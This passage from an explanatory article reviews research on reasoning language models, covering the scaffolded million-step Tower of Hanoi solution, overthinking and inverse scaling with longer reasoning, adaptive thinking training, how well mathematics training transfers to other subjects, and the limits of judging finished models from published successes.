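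In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They supplied the strategy, used fresh calls to a small model for each move, and chose every move by vote. The success came from the system around the model, so it doesn't show that one long chain of thought could do the same, but it does show that the puzzle's length isn't a fundamental barrier. Given the proofs of 2026, it is very inaccurate to say that reasoning models generally collapse on complex problems.

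### Thinking too long, and deciding when to think

Apple's study also found that on easy puzzles, models often reached the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which an early reasoning model from Alibaba worked out 2 + 3 and then solved it again in other ways, giving 13 solutions in total.

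Extra thinking can make a model's answers less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues told models that someone has an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability about the variety of the apple, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude models became more likely to get such questions wrong as they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant number. The researchers designed these tasks to expose failures, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning leads to errors in ordinary use.

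Training can reduce the waste. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used RL to teach a 1.5B model distilled from R1 to skip the reasoning when it didn't need it. On mathematics problems, its responses became 53% shorter on average and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points. So a model can learn to decide, somewhat as a person does, whether a question needs thought, although here the researchers supplied the reward for skipping it.

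### From mathematics and code to other work

Written reasoning helps much more in some subjects than in others. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) combined results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models. Asking for a chain of thought gave large gains in mathematics and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. On a broad test of knowledge, nearly all the benefit came from questions involving an equals sign. Those models had mostly not been through large-scale RL on reasoning, which might have changed the results.

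Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that were good at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. The copy trained by RL also improved on other tasks, while the copy trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general skills. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, however, even RL on mathematics had mixed effects on other tasks.

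Training on mathematics can therefore improve a model's other skills, but not reliably, and there is little reason to expect it to replace practice on other kinds of work. Developers now sensibly train on many kinds of task, which makes transfer harder to detect. If a finished model gives good legal advice, it may have learned to do so from mathematics, graded legal work or law textbooks.

### What finished models can't reveal

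The same difficulty applies to the mathematical results. A finished model combines pretraining, imitation, distillation and RL, and its users add thinking time, tools and sometimes other agents. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort used 10,000 agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). Any of these factors could account for much of a success.

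Outsiders may not even know whether a model had seen part of the solution. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions. He says the company told him that the model did not look up user data, but didn't answer his question about training. Nobody outside the company could rule out that the model used his work, though his account doesn't show that it did.

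Published successes also leave out the failures. OpenAI's October release is more informative than most because it includes figures on how many problems the model attempted. To isolate the effect of RL, a company would have to give the base model and the finished model the same problems, tools and number of attempts. OpenAI has already measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of thinking, so adding the base model to that measurement would be a good first step.
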